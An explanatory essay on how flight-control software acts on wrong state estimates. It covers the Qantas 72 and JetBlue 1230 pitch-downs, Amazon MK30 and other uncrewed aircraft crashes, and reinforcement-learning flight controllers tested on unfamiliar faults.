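The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident report on Qantas 72, explains how the A330 measured this angle. Three small vanes on the forward fuselage line up with the airflow. Each vane feeds its own data unit, which also calculates airspeed, altitude and attitude. Each unit sends its results to all three primary flight computers.

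For most measurements, the computers used the middle value of the three. If the units report 2, 2 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 2 and the reading of 50 has no effect. Angle of attack was an exception because one vane is on the left of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount. If the true angle is 3 degrees and they both read 7, the middle value is 7, even though the left-hand vane correctly reads 3.

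Airbus therefore had the computers average the angle-of-attack readings from unit 1 (left) and unit 2 (right), and use unit 3 only as a check. A rate limit kept the average from changing abruptly. If the reading from unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers ignored new readings and used the last good angle for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

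These rules coped with a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, one that drifted, and a single brief spike. The weakness was at the end of the hold, when the computers accepted one new average without comparing the units or applying the rate limit. Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down on Qantas 72 gives this timeline:

| Seconds after first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | What the computers did | Angle they used |
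|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged units 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 | Spike | 2.3° | Found the mismatch and began the hold | 2.3° |
| Under 1 | Normal again | 2.3° | Kept unit 1, because the spike was so short | 2.3° |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | Ended the hold and accepted the new average | 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 50.6° | 2.3° | Went on using the false average | 26° |
| After 1.6 | Normal again | 2.3° | Applied the rate limit, so the angle fell slowly | Falling to 2.3° |

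At 26 degrees, one protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees to prevent a stall, and another added 6 degrees to counter the tendency of a swept-wing aircraft to pitch up at high speed. The second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold, but the rate limit made the angle fall so slowly afterwards that the nose-down command continued for about 1.8 seconds.

Averaging also made the error look believable. The computers would have switched off the stall protection if the averaged angle had exceeded 30 degrees, but with unit 2 reading 2.3 degrees, unit 1 would have had to read more than 57.7 degrees. A larger error could therefore have led to a gentler dive by switching off the protection.

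### Two pitch-downs over the Indian Ocean

On October 7, 2008, Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard when data unit 1 began sending spikes in its data. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The captain saw that his airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. He was right to distrust his own readings, but the flight computers still took data from all three units, whichever display he used.

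Two minutes after the spikes began, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but the stick had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet in 23 seconds before he could return it to its previous altitude. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the computers commanded a smaller one, which took the nose 3.5 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft descended 400 feet.

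The cabin's downward acceleration caused the injuries. At its peak, in the first pitch-down, it exceeded that of a falling object by about 0.8 g. At that rate, the ceiling would hit an unbelted passenger with a metre of headroom in about half a second. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of those people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

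The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air-data part of unit 1, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that they should. The unit had reported a fault in its other part, which tracks position and attitude, but was still marking its false air data as valid. The crew followed the instructions on the ECAM display, including one to reset a flight computer, but the second pitch-down still happened. The airline's engineers, reached by satellite phone, noticed that unit 1 was common to the fault messages. They suggested switching off a flight computer rather than the unit, which did not stop the warnings.

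Although the crew could not diagnose the fault, they decided to divert to Learmonth, a nearby airport with a suitable runway, because the injured needed help and another pitch-down was possible. The captain flew by hand, descended cautiously in wide turns and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

Two other flights show how much a written procedure would have helped. In 2006, the same data unit failed in the same way on the same aircraft. The crew switched off the unit's air data after 30 minutes, when an intermittent fault light led them to the unit. In December 2008, a similar unit failed on another Qantas A330. Airbus had issued a procedure by then, and the crew switched off the air data in 28 seconds. Neither aircraft pitched down. In Rasmussen's terms, the procedure turned a knowledge-based problem into a rule-based one, which software could also have handled.

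### How the flaw got past the designers

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another. The first version of the angle-of-attack software came from the smaller A320 and had no hold. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight-control design, the two right-hand vanes temporarily gave wrong readings and the computers rejected the correct left-hand unit. Airbus redesigned the software and added the 1.2-second hold. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest an aircraft could rely on a remembered angle while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a new reading when the hold ended.

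In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered a false nose-down command that pilots could not override. It identified only one cause, two data units being wrong at the same time, and calculated the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. It missed the sequence that needed only one faulty unit. The manufacturer of the data units had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure.

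By the time of the ATSB's report, the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with one such pitch-down, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The ATSB found this rate to be within the certification limit for a "hazardous" failure, the category below catastrophic, but it is about 36 times Airbus's own target of one per billion hours. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but the comparison illustrates how a calculation can be correct for the failures it includes and still understate the risk.

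The spare flight computers did not help, because they all used the same rule. Each computer had two channels that checked each other's results. Separate teams had written the software for the two channels, which protects against coding mistakes, but both teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. During the first pitch-down, the channels' results differed because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments. The system then passed control of the elevators to another computer with the same flaw.

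Testing every possible pattern of spikes would have been impractical. The computers checked the readings 25 times a second, so a 1.2-second hold covered 30 checks. If one unit can be either right or wrong at each check, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, patterns. Engineers could have run a narrower test by simulating one spike to start the hold and a second at each later check in turn, which would have taken about 30 runs to reach the end of the hold. The ATSB concluded that systematically examining inputs, particularly during changes from one mode to another, would probably have found the flaw, but cautioned that doing this for an entire flight-control system would be much harder.

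According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus later redesigned the software so that bad data from any single unit could not affect it. Airbus also reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and added the lesson about unusual patterns of bad data to its guidance for designers.

Investigators never established why the data unit's processor had been attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another. They considered most possible triggers unlikely, including software errors and radio interference, but could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Seventeen years later, Airbus suspected that radiation had caused another pitch-down, on JetBlue 1230.

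### JetBlue 1230 and the return to older software

The A320 has two elevator-aileron computers, or ELACs. They convert commands from the pilot's stick or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 can take over if ELAC 2 fails.

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people aboard. The A320 was at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reports in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred during a switch between elevator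 aileron computers (ELACs).

The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the flight path, which it could do without diagnosing the fault. The elevators probably responded to the autopilot's commands once a healthy ELAC was controlling them. The crew then diverted to Tampa. The airline traced the problem to ELAC 2 and replaced that computer, according to a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

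Airbus's investigation focused on bit flips. Computers store numbers as binary digits, or bits, and a high-energy particle that hits a chip can change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The number is then wrong, even if the chip is undamaged. In eight bits, for example, the number 2 is 00000010. If the second digit from the left flips, the number becomes 01000010, which is 66.

Daniels (2026), a software engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear system, describes the usual defences against flipped bits in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Error-correcting memory can repair many flipped bits, but it does not protect numbers held inside the processor. The main defence is voting, in which three channels do the same calculation. Software can add further protection. The A380's landing gear software kept three copies of each critical number, one with every 0 and 1 reversed, so that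 it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

On November 28, 2025, Airbus warned airlines of "a vulnerability with the ELAC B hardware fitted with software L104" on exposure to solar flares. ELAC B is a version of the computer, and L104 was a recent software standard for it. In the worst case, Airbus said, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The same day, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, though they could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The FAA issued its own emergency order. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft in the A320 family, and the remedy was to return to the previous software standard, L103+.

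The possibility of structural failure helps explain why regulators acted so drastically after an event in which the aircraft lost 100 feet of altitude. By contrast, the ATSB had thought it very unlikely that the A330's flaw could destroy an aircraft.

Airbus has not publicly explained what made L104 more vulnerable than L103+. Particles hit the ELAC B hardware equally often whichever standard it runs, so if Airbus's diagnosis is right, the difference must lie in how the software handles a corrupted number. Daniels offers a guess that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies.

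### The dispute over solar radiation

Airbus attributed the vulnerability to intense solar radiation, but critics replied that there had been no unusual solar activity on October 30. If they are right, a solar flare is a poor explanation for the JetBlue 1230 incident. A bit flip is still possible, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system also produce high-energy particles, which reach aircraft even when solar activity is normal. Similarly, in its Qantas 72 investigation, the ATSB found ordinary particle levels at the time of all three data-unit failures but did not rule out a particle strike on that basis.

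Airbus's warning also described what could happen to L104 during a flare, and did not say that a flare had caused this pitch-down. The difference matters for safety because airlines might manage the risk by watching space-weather forecasts if only strong flares could trigger the fault. If everyday radiation is enough, every flight with L104 was exposed, and the case for replacing it immediately was stronger.

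Neither side has shown that a bit flipped. Such an event may leave no physical trace, and an ordinary fault in ELAC 2 could also have started the switch between computers. In its preliminary report, published in January 2026, the NTSB was more cautious than Airbus. It called a concern with the ELAC software's design a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. NTSB Reports still listed the investigation as ongoing in August 2026, with no finding on the cause.

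### What a vote can miss

Voting among three units does not work when units fail together, as the airspeed sensors did on Air France flight 447, or when the error enters after the vote. Three correct angle-of-attack readings would not help if a particle then corrupted the elevator command calculated from them, unless another channel checked that command. Voting can also fail because of timing. On Qantas 72, two healthy units were available throughout, but the computers briefly stopped comparing them with the faulty one.

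Any software that acts automatically on its state estimate has a related weakness. For example, a drone's software may shut off the motors because it has wrongly detected a landing. Envelope protection can have worse consequences because it is designed to override the pilot. The captain of Qantas 72 could not control pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second.

Letting pilots override the protection, as Boeing does, might have shortened both dives. It would also let a confused pilot stall a working aircraft, a more familiar danger. Airbus told the ATSB that its modern, more complex airliners had a lower accident rate than earlier generations. That supports keeping the protections, though better engines, training and warning systems probably account for some of the improvement.

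Another option is to check a reading against a different kind of measurement. The ATSB noted that comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch was one of several checks that could have prevented the accident or reduced its effects. In level cruise the two angles are nearly equal. With the nose only about 2 degrees above the horizon, an angle of attack of 26 degrees would have meant that Qantas 72 was descending at roughly 19,000 feet per minute, but its two healthy data units showed it near its assigned altitude. The ATSB also pointed out that each extra check makes the software more complex and can introduce errors of its own, as the 1.2-second hold had done.

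## Amazon's delivery drones, the YFQ-42A and Ingenuity: crashes with no pilot aboard

When the flight computers on Qantas 72 pushed the nose down, the captain regained control within seconds. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to do that, and someone on the ground may not have time to help. Between 2019 and 2026, two Amazon delivery drones, a prototype air taxi, an uncrewed fighter jet and a helicopter on Mars all crashed after their software got a basic fact wrong: whether the aircraft was on the ground, how its weight was distributed, or how fast it was moving sideways.

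### How a drone detects that it has landed

A drone that lands vertically has to stop its propellers after it touches down, because otherwise it may bounce or tip over, and the blades can injure anyone who comes near. If the propellers stop before it lands, the drone falls, so its software needs a landing detector, a rule for deciding from sensor readings that the aircraft is on the ground.

Amazon's MK30 drone has six propellers and flies itself from takeoff to landing. On December 16, 2024, Amazon was testing new MK30 software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, one drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when it cut power to its propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring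 air resistance, a fall from either height takes about three and a half seconds and ends at more than 70 mph.

The drones measured their height with lidar, which times the reflection of a laser pulse. Light takes about 440 nanoseconds to reach the ground from 217 feet and return, but only about two to return from something a foot away. Raindrops and dust close to the sensor can produce weak early reflections, so the software needs to ignore reflections below a certain strength. If that threshold is too high, the lidar may miss a dark surface that reflects little light, and if it is too low, the software may register a raindrop as the ground.

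A recent software change had made the sensors more sensitive, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). The landing detector probably worked as designed. It received a height near zero while the drone was coming in to land, so it stopped the propellers.

Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported light rain and, citing NTSB documents, said the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's probable cause finding, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of rain or lidar.

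A light shower could have missed the nearest weather station, or Bloomberg may have seen an early theory that the NTSB later dropped. In all the accounts, the height reading was wrong and the update was responsible. The weather still matters for safety because, if the air was dry, grounding the drones in rain would not have prevented the crashes.

Amazon stopped its commercial drone deliveries a month later, on January 17, 2025, to change the software. It told GeekWire (2025) that the Oregon crashes were "not the primary reason". Its main concern was airborne dust around Phoenix, which it said could interfere with an altitude sensor but had never caused "an actual safety issue". That may be true of dust, but false altitude readings had just destroyed two drones. Deliveries resumed after about two months. By then, Amazon had tested its changes in more than 5,000 flights, according to FLYING's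 *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

### The switches Amazon removed

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in at touchdown. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors detected one. Under that rule, the propellers would have kept turning after a false lidar reading at 217 feet, because both switches would still have been open.

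To see the advantage of such a vote, suppose that each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting the ground during a flight and the same chance of missing a real landing, and that the sensors fail independently.

| Rule for stopping the propellers | Chance of stopping them in the air | Chance of missing a landing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports the ground | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
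| Either of two sensors reports it | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two sensors report it | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Two of three sensors report it | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

With two sensors, engineers can make one of the errors very rare only by making the other more common, but a third sensor lets them make both rare. The real MK27 would have done worse than the table suggests, because its two switches were alike. If mud had jammed both switches closed, they could have outvoted a correct lidar, much as the two right-hand vanes outvoted the left-hand one on the A340 test flight in 1991.

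Bloomberg could not establish why Amazon removed the switches. Engineers often drop parts that seem redundant, to save weight and money. One source suggested that Amazon removed them because it had changed how it delivers packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet. But the MK30 still needs a landing detector, because it has to land at its base.

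Amazon called Bloomberg's report "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the drone now used multiple sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. She declined to describe how this worked.

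Amazon has a point, since nobody has tested the MK27's detector under the same conditions and the account of the vote comes from one unnamed person. But if Amazon had to add inputs to stop a lidar error from causing a crash, the software that flew in December presumably lacked that protection. Squat switches are one way to provide it, but an earlier crash shows that having them is not enough.

### An air taxi with switches that crashed anyway

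On June 4, 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing its Passenger Air Vehicle, an electric air taxi prototype with eight lift motors, in Manassas, Virginia. A pilot controlled it from a ground station, with nobody aboard. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the test engineers noticed brief data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds, so the team decided to end the flight, and the pilot commanded an automatic landing. The aircraft descended a little, then its motors went to idle and it dropped onto the runway, breaking the booms that supported its tail.

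The prototype had squat switches, but its software also looked for "jerk", the rate at which acceleration changes. A touchdown produces a sudden burst of jerk, but so does vibration. If a part of the aircraft shakes at frequency f with a peak acceleration A, its peak jerk is

J = 2πf × A.

A vibration that peaks at half a g therefore produces a jerk of about 6 g per second if it repeats twice a second, and about 63 g per second if it repeats 20 times a second. A rapid vibration can register as an impact in this test even if its acceleration is modest.

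Aurora's engineers had set the jerk threshold from vibrations they had measured earlier. On this flight, the shaking matched one of the airframe's natural frequencies and grew stronger through resonance. The vibration reached the flight controller through the structure and briefly exceeded the threshold, so the software switched to ground mode and commanded the lift motors to idle.

The switches could not prevent this because the software entered ground mode if either the switches closed or the jerk exceeded the threshold. Requiring both conditions would have kept the motors running, provided the switches were open, as they should be in the air. But the software might then miss a very gentle landing, which could close the switches without producing enough jerk.

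The aircraft also had a radar altimeter, which measures height with radio waves, but in this test configuration the software did not use it to detect the ground. A rule that ignored any sign of touchdown above about five feet would probably have saved the prototype. The same rule would not have saved the MK30s if it had used their lidar, because the lidar's height reading was wrong. A second sensor is most useful when it is not affected by the conditions that cause the first one to give wrong readings.

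The people on the ground noticed that something was wrong and reacted sensibly. But the automatic landing they chose depended on the faulty detector, and they could do little once the motors had gone to idle.

### Weight and balance on the YFQ-42A

A controller can also have an aircraft's exact position and still command the wrong movement if its model of the aircraft is wrong. This seems to have happened to the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built for the US Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert on April 6, 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights resumed by May 21.

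The centre of gravity is the point at which an aircraft would balance. It moves as the aircraft burns fuel or carries different loads. An autopilot needs both this position and the aircraft's weight, for different reasons.

A heavier aircraft needs more lift. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft that weighs 20 percent more than the figure in its software needs about 10 percent more speed to fly at the same angle of attack. At the speed calculated for the lower weight, the wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle, which brings it closer to a stall. Shortly after takeoff, the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

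In a stable aircraft, the centre of gravity lies ahead of the neutral point, where the extra lift from a gust effectively acts. If a gust raises the nose, this extra lift pushes it back down. The farther apart the two points are, the stronger this correction is. If the centre of gravity moves behind the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose up further.

These values were especially important to the YFQ-42A because of the type of autopilot it used. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, describes it as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. A controller of this type contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and runs it backwards. It starts with the motion it wants and calculates the control movement that should produce it. In a simplified form for pitch, the calculation is

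δ = (I × a − M) / C,

where δ is the movement of the control surface, a is the desired angular acceleration, I is the aircraft's resistance to being rotated, M is the turning force that the air already exerts on it, and C is the turning force that each degree of control movement adds. Weight and its distribution affect I, and the centre of gravity affects M.

Suppose the software places the centre of gravity 20 centimetres ahead of the neutral point when it is only 5 centimetres ahead. The natural nose-down force is then a quarter of the force the software calculates. To raise the nose, the controller adds enough control movement to overcome the calculated force, so the nose rises too fast. Gyroscopes measure the excess and the controller corrects it, so a small error may do no harm, but a large one can use up the available control movement or height before the correction takes effect.

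The same error can make the envelope protection unreliable. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Trimble that the autopilot protects the aircraft by limiting its commands and scaling those limits with speed. The lift at which a wing breaks or stalls does not depend on the aircraft's weight, but the same lift produces more g on a lighter aircraft. A g limit that is safe at one weight may therefore be unsafe at another.

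Such an error could cause a crash in any of these ways, and the public does not know which applied. Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has said which value was wrong, or by how much. They also have not said whether the calculation was faulty or had received bad data, such as a wrong fuel quantity, or how the aircraft moved before it hit the ground. The published explanation comes entirely from the manufacturer and its customer, the Air Force, which was then choosing between the YFQ-42A and a rival drone from Anduril.

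Alexander explained why this autopilot was less proven than others. General Atomics' standard autopilot, for drones that don't manoeuvre hard, had flown almost 700,000 sorties. The new one had flown about 43. A fault that appears on one flight in 50 has a 42 percent chance of not appearing in 43 flights. Alexander said the customer wanted the company to "move quick". The Air Force defended its decision to take risks during testing. Such risks are easier to justify when a crash destroys an aircraft but kills no one.

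The crash provides little evidence about learned systems, because the reported fault was in the autopilot, which handles the basics of flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot", software from other companies that chooses manoeuvres.

### Ingenuity over featureless sand

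NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars on January 18, 2024, on its 72nd flight. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had designed it for up to five flights in 30 days. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter lasted almost three years and flew more than 30 times as far as planned. By the end, it was flying over ground its navigation system had not been designed for.

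Ingenuity tracked its motion with a camera that pointed down. The software found distinctive features, such as pebbles, in one image and looked for them in the next. If the helicopter is at height h and a feature directly below appears to shift by a small angle θ (in radians) in time t, the sideways speed is roughly

v = h × θ / t.

At 12 metres, for example, a pebble that shifts by one degree in a tenth of a second means a speed of about 2 metres per second. The method needs ground with enough detail for the software to recognise the same feature twice. It is also simplest over flat ground, because on a slope, features uphill are closer to the camera than features downhill, so the same shift in the image corresponds to different speeds.

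JPL designed the navigation system for pebbly, flat terrain, which suited the first flights. Ingenuity later reached a part of Jezero Crater covered in steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. Team lead Travis Brown told a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation was "starting to struggle" on flight 70, though its performance was still within the range of earlier flights. On flight 71, the trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for, but seemed undamaged.

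Flight 72 was meant to be a short vertical hop to let the team check the helicopter and locate it. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

Without usable images, a navigation system generally has to estimate speed by adding up accelerometer readings, and small errors accumulate. If the software's estimate of Ingenuity's tilt is wrong, it counts part of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration. A tilt error of two-thirds of a degree lasting the final 12 seconds would alone produce a speed error of about 0.5 metres per second, which equals the sideways speed the helicopter was designed to tolerate at touchdown.

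On Flight 71, unlike in the other cases, the software responded to the navigation trouble. It began a landing, but landing safely depended on knowing the sideways speed, which the failing navigation was supposed to supply. An emergency procedure offers limited protection if it needs the information that has just been lost.

Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios fitted the data and that a lack of surface texture was the most likely cause of the crash. Steep slopes may have contributed. In the team's preferred account, the helicopter hit the side of a ripple while moving sideways and tipped abruptly, which overloaded the spinning blades. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. Because the breaks were so similar, the team abandoned its initial suspicion that the blades had struck the ground. It could not rule out that fatigue, or unseen damage from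 flight 71, had broken the blades just before touchdown.

A pilot on Earth could not have intervened, because a radio signal takes about nine minutes each way at 100 million miles, the distance Grip mentioned, and the flight lasted about half a minute. People could act only between flights, and they chose to take off again from the same kind of terrain after the emergency landing. The only alternative was to leave the helicopter on the ground, though the choice looks risky in hindsight. Ingenuity had already survived one hard landing and far outlived its planned mission.

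### Evidence that could have contradicted the software

At least three of these four types of aircraft acted on a wrong state estimate that no independent check corrected in time. The published cause of the YFQ-42A crash is consistent with the same failure, but too little is known to be sure. Better evidence was available on board in only some of the cases.

| Aircraft | What the software got wrong | Result | Evidence that could have exposed the error |
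|---|---|---|---|
| MK30 | Height | Propellers stopped in the air | Height a moment earlier; the sensation of free fall, as measured by accelerometers |
| Aurora prototype | Contact with the ground | Lift motors went to idle | Radar altimeter; squat switches |
| YFQ-42A | Weight and centre of gravity | Crash after takeoff; details unpublished | Possibly its acceleration along the runway |
| Ingenuity | Sideways speed | Landed too fast | Little, once the camera had no features to track |

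The MK30's own recent readings could have been enough to reveal the error. A drone descending at 10 feet per second needs more than 20 seconds to come down from 217 feet, so a height that drops to zero almost at once cannot be right. After the propellers stopped, accelerometers would have provided further evidence, because they read 1 g at rest on the ground and close to zero in free fall. Half a second into the fall, the drone had dropped only about 4 feet. Software that restarted the propellers then might have saved it, if the motors could respond fast enough and the drone was still roughly level. Amazon has not said whether the MK30 now makes either check.

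The YFQ-42A's weight could in principle have been checked from its acceleration before it left the ground. For a given engine thrust, an aircraft 20 percent heavier than expected accelerates about 17 percent more slowly. Wind, runway friction and errors in the thrust estimate would make the check less accurate, but a large discrepancy could still justify stopping the takeoff. The check would not detect a misplaced centre of gravity.

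The best remedy for Ingenuity was probably a navigation system that can handle terrain with few features, as the investigators recommended. Comparing the helicopter's sensors more carefully could have revealed that its speed was uncertain, but could not have provided the correct speed.

These checks matter because a contingency plan works only if the software detects the emergency. In the MK30's plan, which Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", the drone changes from forward to vertical flight, scans its surroundings and picks a clear place to land. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a delivery. FLYING reports that the collision damaged its propellers but that it performed a contingent landing, and nobody was hurt. The plan did not help the two drones in Oregon because their software had registered a completed landing.

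### One cause, several aircraft

The two MK30s that crashed in Oregon were running the same software in the same place on the same morning, so whatever caused an error in one was likely to cause the same error in the other.

Several drones can also fly with the same wrong information about their surroundings. In October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, and that morning they had finished by about 6:58 and found none. The crane's operator raised it between 7:30 and 8:00, according to the NTSB's account in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The crews had followed their procedure, but it would not have detected the crane until the next scan, due around midday.

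The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane's operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet. Even if both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared it by only 3 feet. The operator estimated that the drones hit the crane lower down, at 150 to 165 feet. But data from the first drone, also in NTSB Reports, placed it at about 200 feet just before it reached the crane. Either the operator misjudged the height of the impacts or the drone was lower than its data indicated.

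The second drone left its base more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped. A simple scripted rule could have prevented the second collision by suspending flights along a route whenever a drone disappeared on it. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the crashes as evidence of a "systemic problem". Its members share the sky with drones and so have an interest in tighter rules for them, but the timing supports its argument.

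In 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand drones failed together and fell into Darling Harbour during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. Nobody was injured. ScienceAlert says the failure was blamed on radio interference. Spare motors and computers do not protect a drone from interference that reaches all of its receivers.

Airlines face this risk too, as the recall of some 6,000 Airbus jets after JetBlue 1230 showed. Two crews may respond differently to the same false reading, but copies of the same software will usually respond in the same way. One person supervising several aircraft remotely could therefore face several emergencies at once.

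Uniformity also lets engineers correct a fault on every aircraft once they understand it, whereas a lesson one crew learns has to reach the others through training. But an update can spread a new fault, so it matters where a company tries it first. Amazon was testing its December 2024 update at a closed range, and both drones crashed there without hurting anyone.

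## Learned flight controllers tested on faults outside their training

An additional rule might have prevented several of the drone crashes, but engineers would have had to think of it before the flight. Learned controllers could reduce the need to anticipate each emergency. Engineers train them on thousands of simulated situations, hoping the learned behaviour will also work in emergencies that nobody simulated. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether it does, using aircraft models and small drones.

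How much a test of a learned flight controller shows depends on how different the test is from the controller's training. Suppose engineers train a controller on rudders stuck at 5 and 10 degrees. A rudder stuck at 7 degrees is a new value of a known fault, while one that swings from side to side is a new kind of fault. A damaged rudder can also require a new decision, such as whether to continue to the destination, which a controller that only holds the aircraft steady cannot make.

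### How a controller is trained

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The controller receives the state of a simulated aircraft, such as its attitude and speed, and outputs an action, such as an elevator movement. The simulator calculates the next state and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the aircraft does what the engineers want. The training algorithm then adjusts the controller to make actions with high rewards more likely. The controller is usually a neural network, a calculation whose result depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights.

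Flight controllers can be trained quickly in simulation. Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances*, trained a drone controller in 50 seconds on one graphics card by simulating 500 drones at once. But a controller may come to rely on details of the simulator that don't match the real aircraft, so engineers randomly vary the simulation. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, gave their simulated aircraft random winds and gusts, noisy sensors, delayed commands and altered aerodynamics.

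Engineers usually freeze a learned controller's weights after training. Some controllers also adapt in flight by using the aircraft's recent motion to estimate how it now responds, then adjusting their commands.

### Why unfamiliar conditions cause failures

A very simple controller shows the problem. Suppose an aircraft is banked at an angle e and should be level. At each step, the controller commands a correction of k × e, and each unit of command reduces the bank by b degrees. The bank after one step is

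e × (1 − b × k).

Suppose b is 1 on a healthy aircraft and k is 0.8. A bank of 10 degrees then shrinks to 2 degrees after one step. If damage halves the effect of the controls, so that b is 0.5, the bank shrinks to 6 degrees, and the aircraft still recovers, but more slowly. If the controls become three times as effective, so that b is 3, the aircraft rolls past level to 14 degrees on the other side, and each swing is larger than the one before. If damage reverses the effect of the controls, so that b is −0.5, the attempted correction increases the bank to 14 degrees.

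Training on a wide range of conditions helps a controller handle more faults, but makes it slower to correct the healthy aircraft. A k of 0.6 works for every b from 0.5 to 3, but leaves the healthy aircraft at 4 degrees after the first step instead of 2. No positive k works if the controls are reversed. A neural network is far more flexible than a single number, but it has the same limits if it cannot detect which condition the aircraft is in.

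Adaptation avoids this problem by estimating b in flight and choosing k to match. *MAVEN* (2026) tested the idea on a simulated 330-gram quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Its controller inferred the condition of the rotors from recent flight. In training, a rotor lost up to half of its thrust. The controller still flew quickly around its course when one rotor lost more than that, a more severe case of the same kind of fault. A policy trained to be robust without adapting failed when the fault became too extreme.

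### From the X-15 to Learn-to-Fly

Engineers built adaptive controllers long before they used neural networks. The X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, flew from thick air, where small control movements had large effects, to the edge of space, where they had almost none. One of the three X-15s had a system that raised its gain, the equivalent of k, until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point.

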